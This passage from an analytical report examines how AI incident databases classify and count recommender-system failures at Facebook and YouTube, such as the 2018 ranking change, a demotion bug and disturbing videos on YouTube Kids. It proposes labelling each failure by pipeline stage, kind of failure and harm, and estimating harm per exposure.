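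By 2020 Facebook knew about the side effects of its 2018 ranking change, according to the documents that Hagey and Horwitz described. MIT's field covers whether an outcome was expected, so "unintentional" fits the harm in 2018 better than in 2020. The AIID dates the incident from 1 October 2018, close to BuzzFeed's complaint that autumn, although the ranking change began in January. One label with one date can't show that the harm was unforeseen at first and tolerated later.

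Classifying "AI" as the main cause of this case is also questionable. Under the definition, human choices such as using poor training data count as human causes. People at Facebook chose to give a significant comment 30 times the points of a like, which seems to be a similar choice.

On YouTube Kids, the uploaders disguised their videos on purpose, even if YouTube did not want children to see them. The label "unintentional" describes only YouTube's intent, so a search for intentional misuse would miss a case partly caused by deliberate deception.

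The timing field separates very few cases. The model labelled 958 of the 988 incidents, or 97%, as arising after deployment. A weight that engineers chose before launch and a service that failed two years later get the same label if the harm in both cases reached users after launch.

### How much one incident can contain

The AIID counts Facebook's bug as one incident. In the 161 days from 1 October 2021 to the repair on 11 March 2022, a service showing 1.6 billion posts a day, which is few compared with Facebook, would have shown about 258 billion posts. The surges were intermittent and most of those posts would have been harmless, but an incident count does not reflect the scale.

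Short, visible failures can have as many entries or more. OECD's *YouTube AI Recommendation System Outage Disrupts Global Service* (2026) describes a recommender malfunction in February 2026 that stopped videos from appearing. It affected hundreds of thousands of users, and YouTube fixed it within about an hour. That outage has one entry, while the suspension of Facebook groups in June 2025 has at least two, because OECD's *Meta AI Moderation Error Causes Mass Facebook Group Suspensions Worldwide* (2025) has the same date and appears to describe the same event.

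Counting a long fault once makes sense for some purposes. An engineer who wants to know how often demotion code breaks should count Facebook's bug once, since there was one fault and one repair, but that count doesn't measure how many people were affected.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to estimate how many separate harms each AIID incident contained. One trial covered conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching incidents for 2025 and estimated that these contained between 10,014 and 110,025 such conversations.

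The same method would be hard to apply to Facebook's bug, because Meta never published how many extra views the posts received. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. CSET's description of the YouTube Kids case also lists the number of children exposed as unknown.

### Faults that never reach a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an incident must pass before it appears in a public database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, and keep a record of it. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition.

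Facebook's bug passed the first stage only after two years without noticeable effects, and it became public only through a leak.

Small obstacles at each stage add up. As an invented example, a fault with an 80% chance of passing each of the six stages would have about a 26% chance of reaching the database. If only 5% of internal reports became public and the other chances stayed the same, the chance of reaching the database would fall to about 1.6%. Nobody knows the real percentages for ranking faults.

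Databases also miss some kinds of harm more than others. Mengesha and colleagues consider sudden, dramatic harm to identifiable English-speaking consumers likely to enter a database, and slow, diffuse harm much less likely. A violent video in Reels is therefore likely to be recorded, but a friend's post that fails to appear probably never will be.

Two studies of public incidents acknowledge similar gaps. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, probably undercounts dependency and other harms that build up slowly. It also includes no accounts directly from children, because every story came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform. The YouTube Kids reports likewise came from news outlets, a petition and YouTube itself.

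*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents and companies' disclosures to investors, acknowledges the same bias towards large, English-speaking companies as the AIID's editors do. All four cases in the table concern YouTube or Facebook. A similar fault at a small shop or a regional video app could harm people without getting press coverage.

### What public records can still show

These gaps are a good reason not to calculate failure rates from incident counts, but the records are still useful because similar failures recur in them. OECD's *YouTube's AI Algorithms Flood Children’s Feeds with Harmful AI-Generated Videos* (February 2026) described YouTube's recommender again promoting unsuitable videos, often disguised as educational, to children, more than a decade after the first complaint about YouTube Kids. An operator can start testing whether misleading titles and familiar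 characters get past its own filter without knowing the exact cause of either failure.

Trends can also be more reliable than totals. Suppose the press reports 1% of ranking faults every year. If recorded faults rise from five to ten, the true number has probably doubled, even though 99% are missing from the record. But reporters may well look harder after a major scandal, and if they start to report 2% of faults, the recorded number would double with no change in the true number.

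Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate harm and exposure separately. They define exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur, which for a feed could be the number of posts shown. If recorded harm rises by 50% while the number of posts shown doubles, harm per post falls by 25%. They call this trajectory "mitigating" because exposure increases but each exposure is less dangerous. If harm per exposure also rises, the trajectory is "escalating".

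Their method starts with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which events count as harm, and over what period. For the YouTube test, the question might be, "In a given year, among 13-year-old girls who have watched ten dieting videos, how many of the next 100 recommendations contain harmful eating disorder content?" The test answers this for simulated girls, and does so better than any incident count because the number of recommendations is fixed.

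Uncertainty about causes is also manageable if annotators record it. Readers who want firm evidence can exclude the labels that Pittaras and McGregor marked as only potential. Paeth and colleagues observe that aviation and cybersecurity have learned from incidents despite missing facts. However, recording uncertainty helps only if annotators are careful about what they mark as known, and the "tuning issues" label suggests that they sometimes claim more than the evidence supports.

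Access to internal records would help more. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* gives the example of a chatbot that insulted minority groups, which GMF's method attributes to "distributional bias". With the developer's data, investigators might trace the bias to the instructions given to the people who rated the chatbot's answers. Facebook's records might similarly identify the faulty line of code behind its bug and the change that activated it in October 2021.

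Even compulsory reporting would leave some gaps. Paeth and colleagues note that operators may not log the relevant data, and that someone may destroy the logs. Nobody can directly observe what would have happened without the system, either.

### Labels by stage, failure and harm

A scheme made for ranking failures could record where in the pipeline the failure occurred, what kind of failure it was, and what harm followed, and it should allow several causes per incident. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* assigns one main failure to each incident, so its figures show the failure closest to the harm rather than the whole chain of failures. For a YouTube Kids incident, this would mean choosing between the filter that missed a video and the recommender that spread it.

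The table applies such a scheme to the four cases, using GMF's distinction between known (K) and potential (P) labels. The classifications are judgments that another annotator might dispute.

| Case | Pipeline stage | Kind of failure | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube Kids | Filtering (K), recommendation scoring (P) | Robustness, from disguised videos (K); filter too weak for ordinary videos (P) | Children saw disturbing videos (K); psychological harm (P) |
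| Facebook's 2018 change | Weights in the scoring formula (K) | Specification (K) | More divisive posts (K); lasting political effects (P) |
| Facebook's bug | Demotion (K) | Software fault (K), assurance (K) | More views of misinformation (K); false beliefs (P) |
| YouTube, July 2026 | Retrieval, scoring or demotion (all P) | Specification (P), missed detection (P) | Harmful videos recommended to test accounts (K); harm to real viewers (P) |

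Meta's statement about "inconsistencies in downranking" places its bug at the demotion stage. The assurance label applies because engineers could see the surge for months without finding its cause. The software fault needs its own label because it does not fit clearly under specification, robustness or assurance.

In the YouTube test, the ranker may have worked as built, which would be a specification failure. But YouTube later removed the videos, which suggests that at least some broke its rules and that its software had missed them.

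These labels separate cases that the existing taxonomies group together. MIT's "toxic content" covers both YouTube Kids, where different ranking weights would not have kept out every disguised cartoon, and Facebook's 2018 change, where a better filter would have done little about the weights. YouTube Kids and the July 2026 test share the labels "psychological" and "children", but the evidence about the cause is much stronger for YouTube Kids. The new labels would also let a search for software faults find Facebook's bug.

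The scheme still doesn't handle changes in what the operator wants well. On the strict reading described in the second section, Facebook's specification failure would have ended if the company came to accept the extra anger. It would help to add dates to the label, such as "unforeseen in 2018, tolerated from spring 2020". But those dates come from leaked documents, and for most operators no such documents are public.

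In some cases, modest evidence could show which label applies. For example, YouTube could say whether its software had already flagged the harmful videos in the July 2026 test. If it had, the failure was in demotion or filtering, and if it hadn't, the failure was in detection.
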